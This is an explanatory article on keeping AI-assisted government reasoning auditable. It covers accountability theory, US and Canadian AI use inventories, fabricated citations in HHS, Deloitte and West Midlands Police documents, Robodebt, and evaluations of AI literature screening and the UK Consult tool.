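# Auditable AI-assisted reasoning in government: deliberation, review and institutional memory

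## What is auditable reasoning in government, and where does AI enter it?

Auditable reasoning in government is official decision-making that leaves a good enough record for someone who took no part in it to reconstruct how officials reached their conclusion and to test it. The practice is much older than computing. Files, minutes and published reasons exist largely so that courts, parliaments and auditors can check what officials did. In AI-assisted reasoning, which is newer, an AI system finds or summarises material, drafts text or makes arguments that an official uses to reach a decision. Much of this work runs on chatbots and office assistants built on large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of writing to generate text. *Governing with AI*, a policy brief by Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues that draws on OECD figures, reports that around 70% of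 countries use AI in internal government processes and that a third use it to support the design and implementation of policy.

The law usually gives the power to decide to a named minister or official, the responsible official, who must be able to defend the reasons afterwards, even when part of the reasoning came from AI. In *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*, Bowie (2026) cites Heloise Dunlop, who studies the civil service at the Institute for Government, a British think tank. Dunlop said that government has to be able to explain how and why it made a decision, and that generative AI makes this much harder to guarantee. Bowie notes that the technology's outputs are not easy to trace or replicate.

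### Why a public body owes reasons

A ministry that withdraws a grant is using public money and legal power over people who cannot take their business elsewhere, and the law increasingly expects it to explain itself, whereas a company can usually drop a supplier without giving a reason. Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (2012) includes the duty to give reasons in the right to good administration, along with the right to see one's own file. British law has moved in the same direction more slowly. According to a Scottish Government guide for officials, there may still be no general rule requiring reasons, but the exceptions are becoming rare. The guide's test of adequate reasons comes from a 1984 judgment: they must deal intelligibly with the substantial questions and leave the informed reader in "no real and substantial doubt" about what the reasons were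 and which considerations counted.

Without reasons, a person affected by a decision cannot tell whether there are grounds to challenge it. In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent*, a 2017 case in the UK Supreme Court, Lord Carnwath tied the duty to give reasons to fairness and to effective supervision by the courts. Administrative Law Matters' *The Duty to Give Reasons* questions the argument from court supervision. Nearly every official decision is open to judicial review, so on that argument the duty should apply to nearly every decision, and judges have to find its limits elsewhere.

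Writing reasons also benefits the writer, because it concentrates the mind and imposes a discipline, as Lady Simler put it in a judgment that the barristers' chambers 11KBW summarise. An official who settles on an outcome and then asks an AI assistant to draft the justification may get a text that would satisfy a court without having done the thinking that makes reasons worth requiring.

### Transparency, explanation, audit and accountability

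Writers on government AI often use the terms transparency, explanation, audit and accountability interchangeably. Transparency means that outsiders can see information about what a public body did. An explanation is an account of why the body did it. An audit is an independent check of that account, or of the conduct behind it, against evidence. Accountability is a relationship in which a person or body must explain its conduct to another that can question it and impose consequences. Each can exist without the rest. A ministry can publish thousands of pages without indicating which of them mattered, or give a clear explanation that its own files contradict. A minister can also ignore an auditor who finds the contradiction.

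*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, sets out to define accountability narrowly enough to establish whether a given body is subject to it. In his model, an actor must inform a forum about its conduct and justify it. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Some scholars consider reporting and debate enough, but Bovens holds that the possibility of consequences, whether or not anyone imposes them, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanction" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anybody but still secure redress.

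In a parliamentary system, civil servants account to the minister, and the minister accounts to parliament, which can call for a resignation under rules that may be unwritten. Courts can set a decision aside, and because they apply detailed legal standards, legal accountability is the least ambiguous kind. An audit office can ask probing questions, expose waste and recommend changes, but it usually cannot enforce its recommendations. It relies on parliament to press the minister, who then presses the head of the agency.

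On this account, open files and freedom-of-information laws do not amount to accountability, because nobody in particular has to examine the information released. Consultation does not either, because people who send in their views before a decision have no power to demand a justification after it. Caputo (2026) makes a related point about "scrutability" in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, which also proposes new legal duties for agencies that use AI. Overseers need to understand the evidence, assumptions and trade-offs in a decision and know which official or institution was responsible for it. Caputo treats both as preconditions of accountability, but neither supplies the forum.

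Even before AI, it was hard to find the person responsible for a policy. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands: a policy crosses many desks, people add to it and move on, and the organisation's conduct ends up as a mixture of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". An AI system can add to the reasoning too, but a parliamentary committee cannot summon it and it cannot be dismissed, so it cannot be the actor in Bovens's sense. The official has to give the account, and needs records to do so. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) applies Bovens's model to algorithmic systems. It distinguishes between records *from* a system, such as logs of what users did and what the system returned, and records *about* it, such as how an organisation commissioned and tested it. A forum examining an AI-assisted decision will often want both, because logs show which answer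 the official received and test results help to show how far anyone should have relied on it.

### What officials use AI for

Most of this use is ordinary office work. The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* lists five common uses: answering research questions, summarising documents, preparing first drafts, producing transcripts or summaries of meetings, and revising text. Although none of these tasks is itself a decision, each can influence one.

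When an official asks an AI system a research question, the answer limits what evidence the official knows about. If the system misses a study, that study is left out without anyone having weighed it. Summaries also leave material out, and the larger the source, the more people rely on the summary instead. According to Régis and colleagues, Canada's federal government used an AI platform to translate and summarise the 11,000 submissions to a consultation on its AI strategy. No minister reads that many submissions, so most people in government will know them only through the summary.

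First drafts set the order of the options and which one looks like the default, and later editors tend to change sentences more readily than structure. Meeting notes become the record of who objected and why. If they leave out an objection, a reader two years later will conclude that everyone agreed. Revision can change how strong the evidence sounds, though it seems the most innocent of the five. Changing "may have reduced" to "reduced", for example, looks like tidying the prose but makes a stronger claim.

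In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) say that discretion generally moves from interpretation to verification. Officials check whether the machine's version looks right instead of working out what the material means, which, they argue, narrows the range of perspectives in policy analysis. They relied on written descriptions of Canadian government systems and did not observe officials at work, so this is a well-founded suspicion about behaviour that they did not measure.

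Officials also report saving time on the same tasks. In a survey by the Australian Government, 330 staff put the daily saving from Microsoft's Copilot assistant at 1.1 hours for summarising information, 1.0 for first drafts, 0.9 for minutes and 0.8 for searching. These figures are likely upper bounds, according to the survey's notes. In the trial described in the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 20,000 British officials were given the tool for three months in late 2024, and survey respondents reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. Some of the time officials save on summarising is time they would have spent reading the documents. Policy teams in the British trial were among the less satisfied users. They found the tool weak on nuance and on sources with several contrasting opinions, which are common in policy evidence. Models have improved greatly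 since 2024, so the complaint is more useful for knowing what kind of error to look for than for judging how often it happens now.

### How much of it there is

The largest public count comes from the United States, where the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, collects an annual inventory of AI uses from federal agencies. The edition it published on 14 April 2026 lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, which had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Caputo reports that 445 uses, or about 12%, are high-impact, meaning they must meet minimum risk-management practices.

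These figures are an imprecise measure of how much agencies use AI. Global Government Forum reports growth of 105% on the previous year, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports nearly 70%, which implies a higher starting figure for 2024. Part of the rise comes from a change in reporting. NASA went from 18 listed uses to 425 but told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much. The inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and about 9% of its entries describe uses that agencies have already retired.

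The bigger gap for AI-assisted reasoning comes from OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), which lets agencies report twenty widely used applications collectively, without an individual entry for each. These include writing first drafts, summarizing long reports, transcribing meetings and searching agency information. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), for example, lists only off-the-shelf products for tasks of this kind. The count of 3,611 therefore probably misses much of the everyday use that feeds into decisions. At a conference covered by FedScoop, Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the large agencies had each reported deploying a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

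The high-impact label is unlikely to cover this use either. It depends on whether AI serves as a "principal basis" for a decision or action, which a summary in a minister's briefing very likely would not. Agencies used that test to explain why many of the 110 uses presumed to be high-impact did not qualify. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that a principal basis can be very hard to identify when the system informs a human, and that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. The briefing summary would meet that broader test.

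Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025. Das and colleagues counted 409 systems at 42 institutions, 86% for internal use and 39% already in production. They conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability", because readers learn that a tool exists but get little help in questioning what officials do with it. In Bovens's terms, this is transparency without a forum. The Canadian and American totals are hard to compare because one entry may be a chatbot for a whole department and another a small experiment.

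### The heating grant

In an invented case, a ministry pays a grant towards home heating costs and is deciding whether to narrow eligibility. The minister is the responsible official. A policy officer asks the ministry's AI assistant, which can search the department's shared files, what happened when anyone tried this before. The assistant returns a summary which includes the statement that an earlier trial cut take-up by 12%. The officer copies the figure into a briefing, and the minister reads it the night before deciding.

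The claim could be wrong in several ways. There may have been no such trial, since language models sometimes invent sources. If the trial is real, the number may still come from a draft that the evaluators later corrected, or from a report on a different scheme in the same folder. The trial may have changed the application form but not eligibility, or run in one region during a mild winter. "Take-up" normally means the share of eligible households that claim, so a fall would mean that people who still qualified stopped claiming, possibly because they thought the new rules excluded them. If the evaluators counted all recipients instead, narrower rules were bound to cause some fall. The summary also leaves unclear whether take-up fell by 12 per cent or by 12 percentage points. If 100,000 households qualify and half of them claim, the first leaves 44,000 claimants and the second leaves 38,000.

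The error can survive even if nobody is careless. The officer checks the briefing against the summary, and they match. The officer's manager assumes that the officer opened the evaluation. The economist who ran the trial has moved to another department, and the finance team, which wants the savings, has little reason to ask. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubt, also makes people less likely to catch the error. If someone does question the figure in a meeting, the AI-written notes may omit the remark. As the figure passes from one document to the next, it loses its provenance, the traceable origin of a claim. In the British trial, Copilot agents that drew on a shared folder struggled to identify the exact documents behind an answer, so the officer might not have been able to recover the figure's source even on the day.

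After the decision, people may forget the claim or, perhaps worse, remember the figure but not where it came from. The decision record is the set of documents showing the question, evidence, alternatives, objections, reasons and people behind a decision. If it leaves out the officer's question, the summary and the original evaluation, an auditor three years later finds a percentage with no supporting evidence. The ministry may never compare actual take-up with what the minister expected. By then the officer has left too, and the ministry has lost its institutional memory of the decision. Institutional memory is the knowledge of past decisions and their results that an organisation can still use after the people involved have gone. When a successor reopens the question and asks the assistant what the department knows, the assistant finds the old briefing and presents the 12% as the ministry's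 own finding.

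## What goes wrong when official reasoning goes unchecked?

The heating grant is invented, but public bodies in the United States, Australia and Britain have put claims as poorly supported as its 12% figure into real documents. In each country, a false source got through because nobody tried to look it up, and outsiders later exposed the error. Australia had already had a worse failure with its Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019 without generative AI. Officials had correct legal advice about the scheme and went ahead regardless.

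### The US teen-pregnancy grants

Since 2010 the US Congress has paid for local programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy. Three quarters of the grant money must go to replicating programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective, and the rest to developing and testing new ones. On 23 June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published the terms for a new round of grants. Every applicant now had to teach "body literacy", by which HHS meant knowing how a healthy body works. HHS cited research to support the requirement, but conceded in the same notice that there was a "near absence" of standards for teaching the subject.

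Two counties and two non-profits sued. Kate Talmor, one of their lawyers, looked up the seven articles HHS had cited and could not find five of them as cited. Two of these appeared to be completely made up, and the other three had titles resembling those of real articles in different journals. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), an unsigned analysis on a little-known site, the real articles did not support the department's claims either. One was a study of sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners, which HHS had cited on how adolescents make decisions about sex.

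On 19 August, in *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Columbia stopped HHS from applying the new terms while the case continues. Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the studies appeared either not to exist or not to support the propositions, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He did not find that anyone at HHS had used AI. HHS did not answer a request for comment from The Washington Post, according to HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* (2026).

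The citations were a small part of the ruling. Cooper also faulted HHS for leaving key terms undefined, for ignoring evidence that abstinence-only teaching does not work, and for changing course without acknowledging it. He would probably have blocked the policy even if every footnote had been accurate. Government lawyers offered milder readings of the rules at the hearing, but he disregarded those readings because the agency itself had not offered them when it made its decision.

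Applicants had a month to design programmes around these terms, and HHS was about to award grants on them. Checking the seven references before publication would have taken HHS an afternoon at most. HHS had also cancelled 53 of the 67 existing grants in late June, telling the recipients that their work did not match agency priorities, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026). The grantees who exposed the false citations won an injunction against the new policy, but it did not restore the cancelled grants, worth nearly $70 million, because Cooper was not sure that his court had the power to order that.

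### Deloitte's review for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the IT system behind automated penalties for welfare recipients. The department wanted independent assurance that the system was working as intended, and the review included checking the system's code against the law. The department published the 237-page report in mid-2025 and said it had begun acting on the urgent findings.

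Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that Deloitte's report cited a book by a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford, that he had never heard of. He told AP (2025) that the book was either hallucinated, meaning made up by an AI model, or "the world's best kept secret". He found up to 20 errors and alerted the media. A journalist then sent a list to the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which later released it with its correspondence. The list included two books Crawford never wrote and an apparently non-existent article by another academic, Carolyn Adams. Deloitte had also given the wrong title for a real article by the welfare-law scholar Terry Carney and cited it in support of modular software design, when Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare. Rudge was most troubled by an invented quotation from a federal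 judge, because the report was in effect an audit of the department's compliance with the law.

Deloitte explained how this happened in a letter that the Australian Department of Finance released. The employment department had approved generative AI only to help analyse the system's code. Shortly before delivery, the Deloitte team also used ChatGPT and an in-house assistant to shorten a summary of a court case and complete the citations in the required style. For the citations, they gave the tools the complete source list. They then reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Few people would expect formatting footnotes to change a report's claims, which may be why the review was not thorough enough.

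Deloitte told the finance department that it had informed its client of the cause of the errors, but Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied that Deloitte had never told the department that AI was the cause. She demanded repayment of the final instalment, A$97,587.11, partly because Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI use, and Deloitte agreed to repay it. By December, the government was reviewing the firm's place on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

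The department's web page for the replacement, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025), attributes the update to "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", but Deloitte had also rewritten the faulty summary of the court case in the body of the report. In its covering letter, Deloitte described adding a note about the approved use of AI on the code, but no note about the uses that had caused the errors. Readers of the new version who wanted to know what had gone wrong would therefore have been led to the wrong AI tool.

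Deloitte maintains that the corrections do not affect its findings, and the department left the recommendations unchanged. Deloitte may be right, since much of the review concerned the code. But if a source can be removed without affecting a recommendation, the recommendation was never based on it. Rudge made a similar point when he called the citations "tokens of legitimacy".

The finance department has since updated its contract templates. When a public body lets a consultant use AI, the consultant must now check the outputs and keep detailed records of its use. Under a government plan reported in Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*, consultants also stay fully responsible for work done with AI. Deloitte already trained its staff to check AI output against the sources, so the record-keeping is likely to make more difference than the duty to check.

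### West Midlands Police and the match that never happened

On 6 November 2025 the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv played Aston Villa in Birmingham without its travelling supporters. The local safety advisory group, which advises the council on events at sports grounds, had barred them on the advice of West Midlands Police. Part of the police advice concerned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

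The home secretary commissioned an inspection. After his team had received about 200 documents, the chief inspector of constabulary, Sir Andy Cooke, set out his first conclusions in a letter, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*. He found eight inaccuracies in the police advice. One, the West Ham match, came from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Others included an inflated number of Dutch police at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam and claims that the club's fans were linked to the Israeli army (The National, 2026). Cooke concluded that the force overstated how far Maccabi supporters were to blame for the disorder in Amsterdam, and that confirmation bias played a part in its advice (quoted by the campaign group Campaign Against Antisemitism, 2026).

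The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, described that bias to the House of Commons. According to the copy of the debate in Westminster Brief's *West Midlands Police*, the force spoke to Dutch police about a match with fan violence but not to police in Greece, Ukraine or Denmark, where Maccabi had played more recently and more peacefully. It also summarised the Dutch evidence inaccurately. This selective search probably did more to bring about the ban than the imaginary match, which attracted a great deal of attention. Even if nobody at the force had used Copilot, the advice would still have contained seven inaccuracies. Anyone could have disproved the match quickly by checking a fixture list, but apparently nobody who handled the advice before the decision did so.

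The missing provenance then caused a second error, in Parliament. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the West Ham match had come from a Google search and denied that the force had used AI. On 14 January 2026 he apologised and told them it had come from Copilot, according to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). Guildford said he had only recently learned this and had not meant to mislead anyone, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. He could have given the right answer the first time if the force had kept an audit trail (an automatic log of what a system and its users did) and somebody had consulted it.

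Mahmood told the Commons the same day that she had lost confidence in Guildford, who later stepped down. The Home Affairs Committee held its own inquiry (its report is on the UK Parliament website), partly because of concerns about what the police had first told it. The committee could not rule out that political pressure had influenced the ban, according to Sky Sports' *Political pressure may have influenced decision to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*. The government promised in its reply, published as the committee's *4th Special Report* (2026), to explore stronger guidance for safety advisory groups.

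### Robodebt

Australia pays benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person could not produce payslips, sometimes from years earlier, the department divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for each fortnight.

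Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Judged by that average, they appear to have concealed A$13,000 while on benefits, so the department demands benefits back.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging of this kind was not consistent with the legislation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, traced what happened to that warning in its 2023 report. In February 2015 officials told the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need a change in the law. A few weeks later the proposal went to cabinet with no mention of averaging and an assurance that no legislation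 was needed. Holmes found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled, because he knew about the warning and did not find out why it no longer applied. Morrison has rejected that finding.

People who reviewed the scheme later found the problem, or could have. Terry Carney, whose article Deloitte misreported in 2025, sat on the tribunal that hears benefit appeals. In 2017 he held that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government did not change the scheme or appeal his decision. An appeal would have risked a binding ruling. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt could not easily learn of his reasoning. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the same year, but the Commission found that officials had misled that inquiry. In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that the practice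 was unlawful, and the department did not have it finalised.

The scheme ended only after Deanna Amato, with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt had no lawful basis. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at more than A$1.7 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. Many of those people had little means of testing the state's reasoning, as in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

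In 2025, Deloitte's team asked an AI tool to shorten Amato's case for a review of whether welfare penalties were working lawfully. As a result, the review misreported the case, which had exposed an earlier unlawful system.

### The other known cases, and the unknown ones

HHS had faced a similar problem before. A 2025 White House report on children's health, from a commission led by the health secretary, cited several studies that did not exist, and at least 21 of the links in its 522 footnotes were dead, according to Washington Post findings summarised by HealthDay. Fortune (2025) covers allegations that a Deloitte report for a Canadian provincial government contained fabricated research. South Africa's draft AI policy is another case. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI hallucinations embarrassed governments.

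Known cases are a biased sample because they include only the errors that somebody found. Each of the four came to light because someone with time, expertise and a reason to look went through the material: a lawyer for the plaintiffs, an academic who knew the field, a police inspector with access to the files, and a legal aid office with a client. Most government papers never get this scrutiny. The sample also over-represents invented sources, since anyone can search for a title and show that it does not exist. Showing that a real study has been misreported requires reading it, and finding a suppressed warning usually requires legal powers to demand documents. We therefore cannot tell from these cases how often official reasoning fails, or whether AI has made it fail more often.

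### Which failures a better record would have prevented

Invented sources are the easiest failure to prevent. If HHS had required a saved copy of every article it cited, staff would have found no copy of at least two of them. The same rule would have caught the invented West Ham match. But it works only if someone applies it to the final text. Deloitte had a complete source list, and the errors came in afterwards, when the tools reworked the citations. Comparing the finished footnotes with the list would have caught them. A log of the prompts alone would only have helped explain the errors later.

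Officials and consultants can also misreport a real source, as Deloitte did with Carney's article and West Midlands Police did with the Dutch evidence. Keeping a copy on file does not prevent this, because the source exists and the reference may be correct. The copy lets a second person check the claim against the source, but that person has to read it and know enough to notice the difference. In most cases, then, a better record would not have prevented the misreporting, though it would probably have exposed it sooner.

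Robodebt is the clearest case of a suppressed warning, and its records were fairly good. The 2014 advice and the 2015 note to the minister both survived, so Holmes could reconstruct events closely, but the records did not protect the people who received debt notices in the meantime. A rule that legal advice must accompany a proposal might have brought the warning to cabinet, although officials who wanted to avoid that could have stopped asking for written advice. In a related problem at West Midlands Police, the contrary evidence was never in the file. A form asking which other forces the police had consulted would have left a visible gap, and somebody on the advisory group might have asked about it.

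In all four cases, it was also unclear who was responsible for checking. The advisory group relied on the police, the employment department relied on Deloitte, and cabinet relied on a minister who had not asked the obvious question. Cooper's account of the HHS notices does not identify who chose the seven articles. A decision record that names the person who verified each important claim could prevent some of these errors, because people check more carefully when their name is attached. It would not have stopped Robodebt, where the Commission had little trouble identifying who knew what. Those officials and ministers had been warned and had the authority to act, but for more than four years nobody with the power to make them explain themselves did so.

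## Can AI gather evidence without distorting it?

When officials use AI to review research or analyse public responses, omissions can enter at any step. They are harder to detect than inventions because readers have nothing to look up. A lawyer exposed the invented articles in the HHS notices by searching for them, but that check would not reveal a relevant study that a search missed, or an objection that a tool failed to pick out of 10,000 consultation responses.

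### Reviewing the literature

In a literature review, the researcher sets a question, searches for studies, screens out the irrelevant ones, extracts the findings from the rest and combines them.

The wording of a question can bias the answer before any search begins. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign and research group based in Germany and Switzerland, describes small tests using prompts like those officials might write in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* In one test, a model had to reply to emails from two German politicians' offices about what the evidence on AI regulation most strongly supported. Its reply to the office of Saskia Esken, of the centre-left SPD, was that the evidence favoured strong regulation, while its reply to the office of Friedrich Merz, of the centre-right CDU, was that the evidence favoured caution. Both offices had asked for an evidence-based answer,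 and both replies gave medium confidence. AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the emails also expressed opposite worries about regulation, which may have caused it instead. Either cause is a problem for officials, because prompting guides often advise them to say whom a briefing is for.

In another test, a model rated an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to an economic institute at ETH Zurich, but at 0.58 when the prompt attributed the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model treated the unexpected source as a reason for doubt. Many people would do the opposite, since an argument that has persuaded an opponent is probably strong. In the heating-grant case, a model that did this might mark down an anti-poverty charity's argument for narrowing eligibility, even though the minister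 ought to read that argument with particular attention.

These effects did not appear every time, and the tests were too small to show how common they are. The tests also do not show that a chatbot has changed any government's decision. Evidence about how officials actually use chatbots is limited and sometimes contradictory. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day using a chatbot to structure his thoughts, but his ministry told AlgorithmWatch that he had not used one in his official role. AlgorithmWatch supports the advice to ask the same question in several ways. An official who gets opposite answers learns that the wording is affecting them.

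*AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025), a study supported by the British government, compares searching for evidence with and without AI. In early 2024, two junior researchers with similar experience separately reviewed evidence on how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK, using the same briefing and the same criteria for including studies. One worked without AI, and the other used ChatGPT 4, Claude 2 and two AI research tools, Elicit and Consensus. Their final lists contained 20 and 22 studies, with only four in common. When the team put the same question to Google Scholar and Elicit, the first pages of results had no papers in common.

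Both lists looked credible, so an official who received only one would have had no reason to suspect that at least 16 relevant studies were missing. The trial does not show that AI caused the omissions, because it did not include a second researcher working without AI, who might also have produced a different list.

AI tools now invent far fewer sources when gathering evidence. *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests by the researchers Haman and Školník. In 2023, Haman and Školník found that two thirds of the papers ChatGPT offered them did not exist, and they advised against using it for research. Two years later, they repeated the test with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool and strongly recommended it. Omissions are harder to track, because counting them requires a complete list of what the tool should have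 found.

Medical researchers often have such a list. In a systematic review, people read the title and abstract of every record the search returns, and a model's choices can be compared with theirs. The usual measure is recall, the share of relevant studies the model keeps. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* tested Llama 3.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 on five reviews of between 485 and 3,966 records. Two of the models kept at least 90% of the relevant studies in every review. The third kept between 77% and 89%, but generally saved reviewers the most reading. At 90% recall, a review with 20 relevant studies loses two. All three models are far behind current ones, so these figures probably understate what is possible now.

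A low score at this step can also be harmless. In one batch in *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, GPT-4o kept only 58% of the records that human reviewers had let through at first reading. The reviewers later rejected the records it had dropped, and GPT-4o kept every study that ended up in the psychiatric review. However, the team needed 1,045 records to develop its prompts, and an official with a week to brief a minister will rarely have a similar set.

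*Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* points out that a record a model discards at screening may be lost for good. A model that screens alone would therefore need perfect recall. It is safer for a person and a model to screen separately and keep every record that either selects. This leaves more irrelevant papers to read, but a study is lost only if both miss it.

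Extraction means taking the method, the sample and the result from each paper. A model can copy a number correctly but lose what it measures, as with the heating grant's 12%. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* reports that most earlier tests of this step used a single model, a small set of papers or a single run, and that several relied on models to assess their own output, so the encouraging results are weaker evidence than they look. In the British trial, analysing the papers took 15 hours with AI and 34 without, the largest time saving of any step. The researcher without AI spent much of that time on papers that did not spell out the mechanism behind their results, which are the papers a quick summary is most likely to get wrong.

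At the synthesis step, two reviews can appear to agree when they do not. Egan and colleagues compared a human review with an AI-assisted one and counted four of the six mechanisms in each as thematically similar. On the shared theme of cost barriers, the human review said that larger firms can more easily absorb the cost of new technology, while the AI-assisted review said that new technology can lower costs and barriers to entry, particularly for smaller firms. A minister deciding which firms to subsidise could draw different conclusions from the two. The AI-assisted review took less time in total (90.5 hours against 117.75), but its draft needed more revision (27 hours against about 18), and the departments that received the drafts thought the human one stronger.

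The pilot by Avis and colleagues is larger and closer to everyday government work. Ten researchers used AI tools on 19 evidence products for the British Foreign Office between October 2024 and April 2025. Of their comments on speed, 44% were positive and 6% negative. Of their comments on quality, 22% were positive and 28% negative, with the rest mixed. The researchers found the tools most useful for getting into a topic and clarifying the question, and less useful for judging sources or writing. The pilot recorded their opinions of the tools and did not measure how much evidence the tools missed.

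### Sorting consultation responses

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Analysts usually read a sample to draw up a list of themes, then assign every response to one or more themes and count the responses under each. Consult, a tool built by the government's Incubator for AI, generates the themes from all the responses. Officials edit and approve the list, and a language model assigns the responses to themes. Officials can then check and correct the assignments.

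*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) covers the tool's first live use, on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The consultation received responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. Officials were impressed with the first list of themes and thought it less biased than one that began from their own expectations. But any short list has to merge some views. For example, this one put all legally protected characteristics into a single theme, which the officials split up.

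The list still had gaps. Reviewers used the label "Other", for a point that no theme covered, 793 times, compared with Consult's 47. Some of the reviewers' uses were mistakes, or negative remarks that they could not place elsewhere. Reviewers later felt that most of the missing themes had been in Consult's original long list and were lost when the tool and the officials shortened it.

Consult also missed themes in answers more often than it assigned wrong ones. The Scottish reviewers added a theme to an answer 1,671 times and removed one 763 times. In Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), a much larger evaluation on health and disability benefits, reviewers added a theme 19,047 times and removed one 6,498 times.

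### Precision and recall

Suppose the ministry in the heating-grant case receives 1,000 responses to its plan, and 50 of them raise a rare objection: the new rules would exclude tenants who pay for heating through their rent. The tool finds 40 of these and wrongly flags 20 others. Its recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged responses that really raise the objection, is 40 out of 60, or 67%. Evaluators often combine the two in an F1 score:

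F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.73

Simpler measures make the tool look better. It classified 970 of the 1,000 responses correctly (97%), but a tool that flagged nothing would reach 95%. Its count of 60 also looks reasonably close to the true figure of 50. If the tool had wrongly flagged only ten responses, its count would have been exactly 50, with ten real objections still missing. Wrong flags offset missed responses in the total, but they don't recover what the missed responses said. One of the ten might come from a housing lawyer who explains why excluding these tenants is unlawful, and that letter alone may be the minister's reason to drop the plan.

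### What the Consult evaluations measured

The Incubator has evaluated its own tool on three live exercises. In the table, F1 measures how closely two sets of themes match, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Subject | What reviewers checked | F1, tool and reviewer | F1, two reviewers | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | All answers, six reviewers | 0.76 | 0.81, from an earlier consultation | Median 23 seconds an answer |
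| Water regulation | A sample, two groups of experts | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 | 22 hours in total |
| Health and disability benefits | 87,738 answers, 125 reviewers | 0.816 | 0.710 | Median 19 seconds an answer |

The benefits evaluation concludes from these scores that Consult's mapping was closer to the reviewers' mappings than those were to each other. The evaluation's design makes that result likely even for a mediocre tool. Reviewers saw Consult's themes already ticked and changed them where they disagreed. When two people correct the same draft separately, each will usually end up closer to the draft than to the other person, because they change different things. Reviewers here left 73% of the answers unchanged. If two reviewers each did that independently, both would leave the same answer unchanged only about 53% of the time. Automation bias probably adds to the effect. A fairer test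 would compare Consult with people who had coded the answers without seeing its suggestions.

The two scores also come from different phases of the work, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes between them. On answers from a campaign website, which the Incubator analysed separately, Consult scored 0.42 and 0.46 against two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the next phase, it scored 0.86 against a single reviewer. The evaluation includes no explanation for the increase, which is too large to attribute to the tool without one.

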